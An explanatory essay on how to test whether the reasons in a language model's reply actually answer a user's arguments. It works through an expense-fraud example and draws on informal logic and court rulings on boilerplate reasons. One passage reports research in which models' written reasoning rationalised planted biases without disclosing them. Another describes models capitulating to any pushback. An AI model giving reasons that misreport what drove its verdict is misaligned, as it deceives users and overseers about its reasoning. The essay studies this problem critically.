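# Detecting generic justifications: how to test whether stated reasons answer the arguments a user raised

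## What it means for a reason to answer an argument

A justification is the set of reasons someone gives for a verdict, such as a court's judgment, a doctor's recommendation or a friend's advice. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce justifications constantly. When people ask them whether a contract is fair or whether to leave a job, they usually reply with a verdict and some reasons for it. Often the person asking has already given arguments of their own. The reasons in the reply may address those arguments, or they may be stock text that would suit thousands of other questions on the same theme.

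In what follows, a consideration is a fact or argument in a case that bears on what someone should conclude or do. A generic justification gives reasons that would read equally well if the user had raised different arguments. A responsive reason explains why a particular argument does or does not change the conclusion. These definitions don't depend on whether the reasons are true. A generic justification can be true and well written, and can support a correct verdict, but a user who reads it learns nothing about whether their own arguments hold.

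### One case and three replies

An employee asks a model whether to report a colleague for a false expense claim. The employee mentions that the colleague repaid the money the same day, that the manager had approved the trip budget in writing, and that the company fired the last person reported for this. On their face, all three points count against reporting. The replies below all advise reporting anyway, so that only their reasons differ.

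A stock reply might run:

> You should report it. Situations like this are hard because they set honesty against loyalty to colleagues, and both matter. But trust in a workplace depends on everyone following the same rules, and small problems tend to grow when people stay silent. It may help to take some time to reflect and to talk to someone you trust.

A listing reply repeats the employee's points and then moves on:

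> You should report it. You point out that your colleague repaid the money the same day, that the manager had approved the trip budget in writing, and that the company dismissed the last person reported for this. These are important points, and they show how carefully you have thought about the decision. On balance, though, honesty is the foundation of a healthy workplace, and reporting is the right thing to do.

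An answering reply deals with each point:

> You should report it. The company lost nothing because the money was repaid, which is a good argument for a mild penalty, but the accounts still contain a claim for something that didn't happen. The written approval only limited what the trip could cost, so it didn't permit anyone to invent an expense. Your strongest point is that your colleague could be dismissed, which would be out of proportion for money repaid within hours. That affects how you should report it, so I'd give your colleague the chance to come forward first, and I'd include proof of the repayment with the report.

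If the employee had instead said that the colleague is new to the job, that the sum was tiny and that the finance team already suspects something, the stock reply could stay the same. The listing reply would need only a new second sentence, and the answering reply would no longer make sense.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A reply is on topic if it concerns the question the user asked. All three replies are on topic, so checking for relevance will not identify the stock reply.

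Mentioning an argument is a further step, but a restatement only repeats or summarises the user's argument without answering it. Among other things, it leaves out whether a fact counts for or against an action. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) divides moral reasoning into identifying the relevant facts, converting those facts into considerations, weighing them against each other, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. For example, "The colleague repaid the money the same day" is a fact, and the consideration is that the company therefore suffered no loss, which favours leniency. The listing reply states only the fact. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) similarly scores how well a model identifies morally relevant features separately from the weight it gives them.

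Answering an argument means saying why it does or does not change the conclusion. A reader can check this from the text alone by comparing the reply with the question. Each argument needs to be checked separately, since a reply may answer the point about the budget but not the one about the dismissal.

Whether an argument affected the verdict is a separate question about the process that produced the text. Researchers call stated reasons faithful if they are the ones that produced the verdict. Stated reasons can be unfaithful. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which experimenters planted biases and the models' written reasoning rationalised them without mentioning them.

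Finally, agreement means that the reply accepts the argument. A reply that rejects the argument and gives a reason still answers it, though users may well feel that the model did not listen.

Suppose a model advises reporting in response to every question about misconduct at work, whatever the details. Such a model could give any of the three replies. The replies would then compare as follows with respect to the manager's written approval.

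| Reply | On topic | Mentions the approval | Answers it | Approval moved the verdict | Agrees with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Listing | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Answering | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

A model can also agree with an argument without answering it, as when it drops its verdict the moment the employee mentions the dismissal ("You're right, it would be better to say nothing"). If it would have given way to any pushback, regardless of merit, that is capitulation. The stock reply, meanwhile, may faithfully report the model's reasons. If the model applies one fixed rule to all cases, "everyone following the same rules" is a fair description of what produced the verdict. Generic reasons and misreported reasons therefore need separate tests.

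### Which arguments need an answer

Users raise so many points that a reply addressing all of them would be unreadable. In informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in ordinary language, philosophers have long debated which points an arguer must address. The debate began with Ralph Johnson's proposal that a full argument needs not only premises and a conclusion but also a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer responds to objections and rival positions.

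Johnson (1999), in *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations*, gives two reasons why arguers must answer known objections. First, argument aims at rational persuasion, and a rational audience that knows of an objection will withhold its assent until it hears how the arguer handles it. Second, arguers must appear to be reasoning, which Johnson calls manifest rationality, and they don't appear to be if they ignore a known objection. Courts similarly expect judges to answer the parties' central arguments. Johnson expects more of an arguer when someone has actually raised an objection than when the arguer merely anticipates it. This higher expectation applies to points that a user types into a prompt, because the user has actually raised them.

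Even so, Johnson limits the duty to serious objections. An objection is serious if it comes with a line of reasoning, makes the argument appear wrong, and challenges a premise the argument needs. The first condition fits chatbot conversations rather badly because people often leave their inferences unstated. The employee wrote that the manager had approved the budget but did not say what followed from that. For Johnson, such a bare observation is an undeveloped objection, which the arguer has no obligation to address.

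Trudy Govier's standard suits this situation better. In *Arguing Forever?* (1997), Govier distinguishes an Exhaustive Case, which answers every objection raised up to a given time, from a Good Case, which answers only the dialectically significant ones. An objection can be significant because it would defeat the argument if it held, or because the audience takes it seriously, in which case the arguer should respond even if the objection seems silly. Govier admits that this is a rough guide and that the factors need weighing against each other. When the audience is a single user, though, the standard fairly clearly requires a response, if only a short one, to any point the user offered as a reason.

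Govier treats a reply to an objection as a supplementary argument, which must meet the same standards as any other argument. Mentioning the objection and saying anything at all in reply is therefore not enough. The standards are acceptability (the audience can rationally accept the premises), relevance (the premises bear on the conclusion) and grounds (together, the premises give sufficient reason for the conclusion).

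By these criteria, the listing reply's sentence "Honesty is the foundation of a healthy workplace" is acceptable to most people and relevant to the verdict that the employee should report, but it is not relevant to whether the manager's approval excuses the claim. A sentence can support the verdict without answering the user's argument, so an evaluator has to check its relevance to both. The corresponding sentence in the answering reply, that a spending limit does not give permission to invent an expense, is relevant to both.

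Johnson (2007), in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus*, adds that an arguer cannot meet an objection by repeating the premises under attack, because that begs the question. The arguer has to offer something new. Johnson's example of a poor response comes from the philosopher John Searle. L. Jonathan Cohen had argued in detail that "illocutionary forces", a central notion in Searle's theory of language, do not exist. Searle replied in a published footnote that reported Cohen's conclusion and added that it "seems unwarranted". Johnson allows that Searle had perhaps met the bare obligation to respond, but finds the response far from adequate because it gives no grounds. The listing reply has much the same problem.

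*The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (Johnson, 2002) gives three conditions for a good reply to objections: the arguer must state the objection accurately, respond to it adequately, and choose the appropriate objections to respond to. A model can fail the accuracy condition in a way that is hard to detect with a keyword search or a quick reading. For example, suppose a user argues that their manager approved the budget, and the model replies, "the fact that your manager approved the claim does not make it right". The model has replaced the budget with a claim, so it has answered an argument the user didn't make.

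Govier also noticed that requiring every argument to include replies to objections could lead to an endless regress, because each reply is itself an argument. The Good Case limits this regress by requiring replies only to objections that are significant at a given time. For the expense claim, this means that a reply can answer the employee's argument without anticipating what the employee will say next.

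According to Henselmans and colleagues' summary, Douglas Walton and co-authors catalogued argumentation schemes, which are stereotyped patterns of everyday reasoning such as argument from consequences or argument from analogy. Each scheme has critical questions that identify the conditions under which an argument of that pattern fails. The employee's point about the dismissal is an argument from consequences, so one can ask how likely the consequence is and whether anything could prevent it. The point about the budget appeals to a permission, so one can ask whether the permission covers this act. Govier's test identifies the points that need a response, while critical questions help determine what the response should contain. They can also serve as follow-up questions in a test, which is how Henselmans and colleagues use them.

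Answering objections may also matter for understanding one's own position. Govier reports a study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about the causes of school failure, reoffending and unemployment. Half could not state any objection to their own view. Kuhn concluded that people who do not understand the alternatives do not fully understand their own position either. Whether this applies to language models is an open question.

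### Whether a good general reason is enough

Some philosophers would say this asks too much. On the traditional account, a good argument needs only true premises that entail its conclusion, so what the listener said beforehand makes no difference. *Three Objections to the Epistemic Theory of Argument Rebutted* (Aikin, 2008) describes a related position, the epistemic theory of argument, which evaluates arguments by whether they give reasons that lead towards knowledge. A defender of the stock reply could argue on these grounds that if employees ought to report false claims, then this employee ought to report this one, and tailoring the explanation is a courtesy.

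Govier answers that listeners can doubt true premises and valid steps, so anyone who wants to persuade them by reasons will have to say more. That is correct, but it concerns only persuasion. Practical questions allow a stronger reply, because the general reasons usually have exceptions. Two arguments can both meet Govier's three criteria and still point to opposite conclusions. For example, one may be "honesty matters, so report" and the other "the penalty would be grossly excessive, so don't". Repeating the argument from honesty does not show that it outweighs the argument about the penalty.

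There is a similar difficulty in moral theory. *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) examines principles that rest on generic reasons, which operate in only some of the cases the principle covers. Such principles appear to overgeneralise. If expense rules exist to protect the company's money, it is unclear that this reason still applies when the colleague has repaid everything within hours. Someone who relies on the rule then has to find another reason, such as the need for accurate accounts. The answering reply gives such a reason, while the stock reply only cites the rule.

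In a more recent dispute about experts and the public, Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that people lose their warrant for trusting experts unless the experts are seen to address even poor objections. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, disagrees, holding that experts may leave irrelevant, ill-thought-out or bad-faith objections unanswered. Levy argues that a layperson can reason that experts would already have dealt with any good objection, and that news of any resulting change of mind would have spread. Against Joshi, Levy adds that if laypeople cannot tell good objections from bad ones, they cannot tell good answers from misleading ones either.

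Levy's defence works for well-known claims of public importance, and Levy concedes that it does not extend to fine details or to subjects that few people follow. The employee's three points have almost no public importance. No community of experts has considered this trip and this manager, so the employee cannot take reassurance from experts' silence. The point about smoke and mirrors is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a user's sense of having received an answer is weak evidence that the reply contains one.

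A general reason is enough for points that have no bearing on the matter. If the employee had added that the colleague filed the claim on a Tuesday, the reply would need to say at most that the day is irrelevant. So an evaluator cannot just count the user's points and demand a paragraph on each.

### The facsimile problem

An answer may meet every standard above and still come from a process that has little to do with the reasons it states. Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, made this point in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) that a model is not competent if it makes predictions without responding to the relevant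 reasons.

Haas and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the facsimile problem. As Henselmans and colleagues describe it, a language model's architecture doesn't guarantee that the process behind a moral output resembles the reasoning the output displays. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes the problem as telling reasoning apart from the reproduction of patterns in training data, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the imitation of moral reasoning by a model without stable commitments. These last two are different faults, since one model could consistently reproduce a familiar argument about expense fraud, while another could construct a new argument and contradict it the next day.

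In either case, the sentence about the manager's approval would be the same as in the reply that answers the argument. A reader can tell whether a reply is on topic and whether it mentions, answers or agrees with an argument, but not whether the argument influenced the verdict. To test that, Haas and colleagues want tests designed to expose models' failures, using cases the models have not seen before and details that testers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. They also want the same scenario presented in different wordings and formats, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply.

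Zhu and Lazar think the pessimism about models' moral reasoning has gone too far. They revisited a benchmark in which philosophers had written scoring rubrics for moral dilemmas, and asked models to write their own. On 100 cases, the rubrics by three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, whereas the same models' open-ended answers had scored only 68.2% to 71.9%. They conclude that the models have more moral knowledge than their answers show, and attribute part of the shortfall to flaws in the human rubrics.

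LLaMA 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' content when it wrote rubrics, close to the 83.6% captured by Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was much wider in open-ended answers, where LLaMA captured 54.4% and Gemini 71.9%. A model can evidently list good considerations without being able to use them well in an answer, so a reply that names all the right points is weak evidence that the model can answer them.

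## What courts accept as an answer, and why they reject boilerplate

When an official refuses a visa or withdraws a grant, the person affected can often ask a court to review the decision. In many such cases the judge checks whether the official's reasons deal with the person's arguments, instead of deciding the matter afresh. Judges have been doing this for decades, and they have had to explain in writing why some reasons pass and others fail. They call generic justifications boilerplate. Someone evaluating a language model makes much the same comparison between a prompt and a reply.

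### The Canadian standard

The fullest account comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada c. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and the registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate. The Court ruled for Vavilov and used the case to set out how judges should review decisions by government agencies and tribunals.

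Under reasonableness review, the default standard in Canadian law, judges examine the official's decision and the justification given for it, not what they would have decided themselves. A defensible outcome isn't enough if the reasons are bad, because the official has to justify the outcome to the person affected through those reasons. The Court therefore assesses the quality of a justification separately from the correctness of the verdict, as an evaluator also needs to do.

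The Court requires reasons to "meaningfully account for the central issues and concerns raised by the parties". It links this duty to the right to be heard, because reasons are the main way officials show that they listened. Officials need not respond to every argument or line of analysis, since that would paralyse agencies and slow justice for everyone. But if they fail to grapple with a central argument, a judge may doubt whether they were alert to the case. The Court adds that writing reasons with care may also help officials notice gaps in their own thinking.

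This is close to Govier's Good Case, which answers significant objections and leaves out the rest. In a passage on how officials interpret statutes, the Court also explains when an omission matters. Missing a minor point is unlikely to undermine a decision, but leaving out a point is indefensible if the official might well have reached a different result after considering it. By that test, the colleague's likely dismissal is central to the expense-claim case from the previous section, because it could plausibly change the advice.

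Officials must give fuller reasons when the consequences of a decision are harsh. If it threatens someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, they must explain why it best reflects what the legislature intended. Daly (2021), in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Contemporary Administrative Law*, reads this as putting the perspective of the affected individual at the centre of reason-giving. Daly also points out that officials must demonstrate that they considered the relevant material, and that judges should not assume they did.

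In paragraph 102 of the *Vavilov* judgment, the Court quotes a 1990 article by two legal scholars to warn against reasons that repeat the wording of the statute, summarise the parties' arguments, and "then state a peremptory conclusion". Even an accurate summary doesn't analyse the arguments, and the Court objects that such reasons rarely help a reader understand why the decision-maker reached the result. The listing reply to the employee follows the same pattern, with a general principle about honesty in place of the statute.

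The Court accepts that agencies use standard wording, templates and checklists, provided that officials still make a real decision in each case. People are entitled to expect similar treatment in similar cases, so a tribunal that hears the same argument a hundred times may reasonably give the same answer each time. Repeated text is therefore a sign of boilerplate only where the arguments differed. An evaluator who measures only how often a model reuses its sentences will penalise some replies that are merely consistent.

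### A careful decision that missed two arguments

In *Mason v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada applied these rules to a decision that was not boilerplate. Prosecutors had charged Mason, a foreign national, with attempted murder after a shooting at a concert, but the case ended without a conviction. The government then sought to exclude Mason from Canada under a clause covering acts of violence that might endanger people there. The clause sits among provisions on security, and Mason argued that it applied only to violence connected with national security.

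The Immigration Appeal Division, a tribunal, disagreed. It gave proper reasons, comparing the clause with those around it, consulting a dictionary and discussing an earlier ruling that favoured Mason's reading. But it did not mention two other arguments Mason had made, both based on the structure of the statute.

One argument concerned how people can escape exclusion. People excluded on security grounds have to satisfy a minister that letting them stay is not contrary to the national interest. People excluded for a crime can also ask for relief on humanitarian grounds, and a pardon can lift the exclusion altogether. On the tribunal's reading, Mason was therefore worse off than if a court had convicted him of the same act. The other argument concerned the risk assessment before removal. In criminal cases the minister asks whether the person is a danger to the public, and in security cases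 whether the person is a danger to the security of Canada. Mason took this to mean that Parliament meant two different kinds of danger.

The Federal Court of Appeal had excused the omissions because the quality of the tribunal's overall reasoning made it confident that the tribunal had implicitly considered both points and found them outweighed. The Supreme Court saw no basis for that confidence. Mason had presented both points as "core planks" of the case, and the tribunal's silence on them while it answered other points made it more doubtful that it had considered them. The tribunal had also ignored Mason's warning that its reading would extend to bar fights and schoolyard fights. The Court described each of the two structural arguments as important but "not in itself determinative", and still required the tribunal to answer them.

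Grading a reply on its overall impression risks repeating the Court of Appeal's mistake. An intelligent discussion of four arguments is not evidence that the writer considered a fifth, and it may make the omission harder to notice.

In *Mason*, the Court also faulted the tribunal for overlooking international refugee law, although nobody had raised it before the tribunal. Paul Daly's *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* (Administrative Law Matters) notes the tension between this finding and the idea that reasons should respond to the parties. A decision-maker can answer everything the parties argued and still leave out something it had a duty to consider. A model's reply can have the same gap, for instance if it doesn't mention that the employee had a legal duty to report fraud, and the employee didn't know about that duty. The omission would be serious, but an evaluator should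 score it separately because it isn't a failure to answer the user.

### Answered at all, and answered adequately

Daly, who holds a research chair in administrative law at the University of Ottawa, divides the judge's task into two steps in *Responsive Reasons in Administrative Law* (Administrative Law Matters). The judge first asks whether the decision-maker responded to a relevant point at all. Deciding which points are relevant takes some judgement, but whether there was a response is a yes-or-no question that the judge can answer without deciding who was right. The judge then asks whether the response was adequate. This is easy to decide when the response is perfunctory or simply asserts a conclusion, and Daly singles out boilerplate as particularly troublesome. A fuller response requires the judge to look more closely at the merits.

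This division is useful because the two steps need different graders. A careful reader with no legal training could probably check whether the tribunal mentioned Mason's point about pardons, but judging whether a reply was any good would take someone who understands immigration law.

Administrative Law Matters compares two Supreme Court cases that illustrate the first step. In one, a postal workers' union argued that the employer's duty to inspect the workplace every year covered mail routes and letter boxes as well as the local depot. An appeals officer ruled for the employer, and the Court upheld the ruling because the officer had dealt with the parties' submissions throughout. The officer had overlooked one provision, but nobody had raised it, and if anything it would have supported the ruling. In the other case, Ontario's information commissioner wrote detailed reasons for releasing the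 premier's letters to ministers. The Court found the decision unreasonable, partly because the commissioner had not acknowledged the Cabinet Office's argument that deciding when and how to announce policies is itself part of cabinet deliberation. Both decisions were thorough, so a reader could not have distinguished them by length or detail.

The cases on adequacy are more varied. A disciplined lawyer in British Columbia asked a tribunal not to publish the lawyer's name. The tribunal briefly refused, and the lawyer won in court because the tribunal had not grappled with the circumstances that made the case unusual. A person who had lost passport services for three years over fairly minor misconduct was entitled to a "sufficiently individualized" assessment. The federal cabinet, by contrast, owed less explanation when it used a broadly worded power after a long process in which experts had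 already reported. Daly accepts that no formula can settle adequacy. Competent graders will sometimes disagree about it for good reasons, but that doesn't make the question meaningless.

Daly's *Vavilov for Administrative Tribunals*, published on Administrative Law Matters, also turns the case law into advice for people who write decisions. It recommends that tribunal members briefly set out the parties' key arguments and explain why they reject any of them, and it says the losing party probably needs more of a response than the winner. Likewise, the arguments a chatbot rejects deserve most of the space in its answer, because a user who is told "report it anyway" needs more explanation than one who is told "you're right".

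### Ireland, the United Kingdom and Strasbourg

Irish judges have been especially blunt about public bodies that say they considered an argument without showing that they did. In *Balz and Heubach v An Bord Pleanála* (2019), which Administrative Law Matters quotes at length, the national planning board had dismissed an objector's submission as irrelevant. The Irish Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because public bodies should address relevant submissions and explain why they don't accept them. The board had also opened its decision by saying it had considered everything it was obliged to consider and nothing it was not permitted to. The Court called this "administrative throat-clearing", found the tone defensive and circular, and worried that language chosen to protect a decision from legal challenge would also keep ordinary readers from understanding it.

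Chatbots also use boilerplate, such as "I've thought carefully about everything you've shared". The sentence would fit any conversation, so it gives no evidence of thought. In *NECI v Labour Court* (2021), a case about an order fixing employment terms across a sector, the Irish court said that decision-makers must engage with significant submissions and, where someone has legitimately raised a question, give a substantive response with reasons.

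The leading British authority is more lenient. *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) concerned a Gypsy woman who wanted permission to keep living on her land in the Green Belt, where planning rules restrict building. A planning inspector had granted permission, the Court of Appeal had overturned it, and the House of Lords restored it. Lord Brown explained that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must show what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need to cover only those issues. A person who challenges the reasons must also show that the defect caused them substantial prejudice. So a British court may uphold a decision whose reasons have gaps, and the result of a case is an imperfect guide to how good the reasons were.

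The European Court of Human Rights encounters stock reasons mainly in cases about detention before trial. National judges must give relevant and sufficient grounds for keeping a suspect in custody, such as a risk of flight, and the court does not accept grounds that are "general and abstract". In *Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016), it found that the Moldovan courts had listed the legal grounds for detention without trying to show how they applied to the applicant. In *Dolgova v. Russia* (2006), a Moscow court had used one summary formula to extend the detention of dozens of defendants at once. A risk of flight is a good reason to detain someone, but the formula would have read the same for a defendant with a passport and money abroad as for a student who lived with her parents.

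### The American rules

In the United States, the main test comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about a federal agency that had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. *Thakur v. Trump*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, restates the test. An agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or if it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". It also acts unlawfully if its explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to a difference of view. The agency in *State Farm* failed the test because it had not considered simply requiring airbags.

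When agencies make general rules, they must also publish a proposal, invite public comments, and respond to the significant ones when they issue the final rule. As in Canada, they don't have to respond to trivial points.

American judges also hold agencies to the explanation they gave when they made the decision. Judges don't infer an agency's reasoning from silence, and they reject justifications that its lawyers think up later. Graders could apply the same rule, since a knowledgeable reader easily fills in the missing step in a model's argument and then gives the model credit for it.

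### The form letters in *Thakur v. Trump*

In spring 2025, three federal agencies cancelled research grants in bulk as part of the Trump administration's campaign against spending on diversity and other subjects it disfavoured. By the time six University of California researchers sued, their university had lost more than $324 million in federal grants. The letters the researchers received are an unusually clear example of generic justification.

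The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent four identical letters ending grants for work on subjects as different as methane from landfills and the health effects of wildfire smoke. It told each recipient that the grant no longer served "program goals or agency priorities". It then listed possible faults: the grant funded programmes that conflicted with its policy of prioritising merit, fairness and excellence, or that involved fraud, abuse, waste or duplication, or that otherwise did not "serve the best interests of the United States". A researcher could not tell whether the agency suspected fraud or had just changed its mind.

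The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) used the same text to cancel a history professor's grant and its support for the Mark Twain Project, which it had funded continuously since 1967. The agency cited "several reasonable causes" and a new direction "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The National Science Foundation (NSF) told recipients it had "carefully and individually reviewed" every award, but the only reason it gave for cancelling theirs was that they did not align with its current priorities.

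On 23 June 2025 the district judge, Rita Lin, found that the terminations were probably arbitrary and ordered the agencies to restore the grants temporarily. The agencies did not dispute that the letters were their whole explanation. Lin found that, by referring to priorities, the agencies showed that they had changed their position but gave no reason for the change. Readers could not tell which item on the list had led to a given termination, let alone why a particular project conflicted with the agency's priorities. There was also no sign that the agencies had weighed the researchers' reliance on money promised over several years, or the waste of stopping projects halfway.

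The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that nobody had properly reviewed the individual grants, based on more than the wording of the letters. The terminations came in large, rapid waves. The NSF had picked out grants through keyword searches, and some projects seemed to have lost their funding because of words such as "biodiversity" in the title. The NEH admitted that its letters cited the wrong executive order. The EPA told the court that it had acted independently of any executive order, after publicly announcing that it was carrying out such orders. The identical letters were enough to show that the stated reasons were generic, but the other evidence was needed to show how the agencies had actually chosen the grants.

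Those choices seem to have had a more specific basis than the letters disclosed. NEH staff, for example, had used spreadsheets that rated each grant's connection to the executive orders on diversity as high, medium, low or none. The stock reply described in the previous section accurately reports a model's one fixed rule, but the stock text here probably hid the real criterion. A generic justification can therefore be either honest or misleading about the process behind it.

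On 26 May 2026, in *Thakur v. Trump*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the injunction for the class of researchers who had challenged the form letters as unexplained. The Tucker Act sends contract claims against the federal government to a specialised court. In August 2025 the Supreme Court had applied that principle to a very similar dispute over health research grants, so the appeals judges concluded that Lin probably lacked jurisdiction over this claim. They therefore did not need to address the government's argument that the terminations were not arbitrary, and they neither approved nor criticised what Lin wrote about the letters. They upheld the injunction on free speech grounds for a second class, whose grants the agencies had ended because of perceived views on diversity or environmental justice.

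Lin's reading of the letters is still persuasive, but it is one judge's preliminary finding, so lawyers can't cite the case as settled authority that such form letters are unlawful.

### Reasons written by machines

A second lawsuit over the NEH's cancellations showed how a chatbot had supplied the reasons. Ascher (2026), a lawyer and critic of the administration's use of AI, describes the case in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*. A federal court decided it, as *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, in May 2026. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, had pasted descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE then adopted the outputs as the basis for ending more than 1,400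 grants.

ChatGPT's whole analysis of a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policies was "#DEI". Most of the other rationales that Ascher quotes are more specific. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, the killing of Black citizens of a Louisiana town in 1873, because the film explored an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". That rationale would make no sense for the plastics study. But a reason can be specific to a case and still not justify the decision. This one is a poor reason for withdrawing money because it names a feature of the film without explaining why that feature should count against it.

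The court found that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's output, but the judge replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the rationales, so they were the government's own. Because the case was about discrimination, it offers little guidance on how specific a machine-written reason needs to be.

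*ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, an April 2026 ruling by the Quebec Superior Court, concerned a machine-written decision with a different flaw. An association representing care homes had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from the public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the association had missed a 90-day deadline. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court found that the cases and scholarly works central to the arbitrator's reasoning did not exist. It concluded that the arbitrator had in effect handed the decision to an AI system without checking the result, and set the award aside.

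The parties had a right to a decision by the person they had chosen, and the court treated the invented sources as proof that they had not received one. The court did not rely on generic wording, and it added that an award need not be overturned merely because an arbitrator used AI or cited something wrongly. If the arbitrator had replaced the false citations with accurate ones, an award with much the same prose might have stood. Invented sources are easy to prove once someone looks them up, but a stock paragraph with accurate citations gives a court much less evidence.

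In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles such customers to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the customer can understand, and that giving the customer a complex formula does not meet this requirement. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

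This duty differs from the one in *Vavilov* because the customer had made no argument to answer. It requires faithfulness, meaning that the explanation has to describe what actually produced the refusal. The Court's suggestion can also be tested. If a lender tells a customer that a higher income would have changed the outcome, someone can enter the higher income and check whether the outcome changes.

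### Whether agencies should answer public comments with AI

American agencies sometimes receive huge numbers of comments on a proposed rule, and sorting and answering them takes a lot of staff time. In 2025 DOGE proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations, and claimed this would save 93% of the working hours. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the plan allowed twelve minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second per comment. DOGE has since disbanded, but officials at the Department of Transportation have reportedly planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini.

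In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida lays out the case for automation before arguing against most of it. Scholars have complained for decades that rulemaking is slow and burdensome. If software took over the most tedious parts, officials could spend more time on the substance of their rules, and an agency might reply individually to far more people than it does now. Human officials are also an imperfect benchmark, because they may have invested so much in a proposal before the comments arrive that they don't read them with an open mind.

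Many of the uses people defend are also more modest than DOGE's plan. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies will still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after they use the AI tools. The EPA has announced that it will use AI to sort and categorise comments under human supervision. Ascher criticises the NEH affair but thinks language models may be well suited to setting out competing views and finding weaknesses in a draft.

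Aida's main objection is that the law treats a written response as evidence that the agency considered the comment. That was reasonable when only a person who had read a comment could write a sensible reply to it. With a language model, an agency could publish a detailed and courteous answer to every objection without anyone there reading even the best comments in full. The public would probably take the extra detail as a sign that the agency had been more careful.

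Writing a reply can also change the writer's mind, a benefit similar to the one the Canadian court saw in drafting reasons. Aida describes a hypothetical agency that tells a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee given that instruction might start to have doubts halfway through and mention them to a manager, while a model would be more likely to carry on. The resulting replies could each address a particular comment and give a reason against it, even though no comment had any chance of changing the rule.

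Ascher and Lewis make the legal version of this argument. The statute requires agencies to consider comments as well as reply to them, and a federal appeals court has warned that officials may breach the duty to consider if they depend on severely skewed staff summaries. An official who approves a model's summaries and answers without checking them would run the same risk. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and concede that this scenario may prove unrealistic, and that real human involvement would change their conclusions.

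Hardly anyone in this exchange defends replies that no person has read, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They differ more on what a reply is for. If it is meant to tell commenters why they lost, a good answer drafted by a model works as well as one drafted by an official. The critics have the better argument if a reply is meant to make the agency think again, because readers can't tell from the text whether that happened. Their case would be stronger with evidence that officials who write their own replies often change their minds, but Aida admits that the evidence is unclear. The existence of a legal test for final rules that stray too far from the original proposal suggests that agencies sometimes change course after hearing from the public.

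Aida proposes that agencies disclose when they use AI on comments, and perhaps also which prompts and models they use. The prompts would be especially revealing because an instruction to reject every criticism would prove that the agency had made its decision in advance, which the replies alone could not prove.

### What an evaluator can borrow

Several of the questions judges ask apply almost unchanged to a model's reply.

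| Question | Where it comes from | How to use it on a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did each central argument get an answer? | Supreme Court of Canada in *Mason* | List the user's main arguments before reading the reply, and give no credit for an argument because the reply handles others well |
| What remains without the summary and the conclusion? | Supreme Court of Canada in *Vavilov* | Cross out every sentence that repeats the user's points or states the verdict, and judge the rest |
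| Does the writer show attention or only claim it? | Irish Supreme Court in *Balz* | Ignore sentences such as "I have considered all your points" |
| Which of the listed reasons applied? | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Thakur* | Mark down replies that offer several possible grounds and choose none |
| Could the missing point have changed the result? | Supreme Court of Canada in *Vavilov* | Treat an omission as serious only if the answer is yes |

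If the summary and the verdict are crossed out, the reply that only lists the employee's arguments is left with some praise and the remark that honesty is the foundation of a healthy workplace. The reply that answers the arguments loses very little. The rule about harsh consequences also applies here. Because the colleague could lose a job, a reply that ignores the dismissal is worse than one that ignores the travel budget, even though each misses one argument out of three.

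Other parts of the legal approach don't apply to language models. Judges treat reasons as evidence that an official listened because the official is accountable for them and can face questions, criticism or a fresh hearing. A language model holds no office, and it can produce a paragraph that responds to an argument even if the argument didn't influence its verdict. Good reasons were never certain proof that an official had paid attention, and they are much weaker evidence that a model has.

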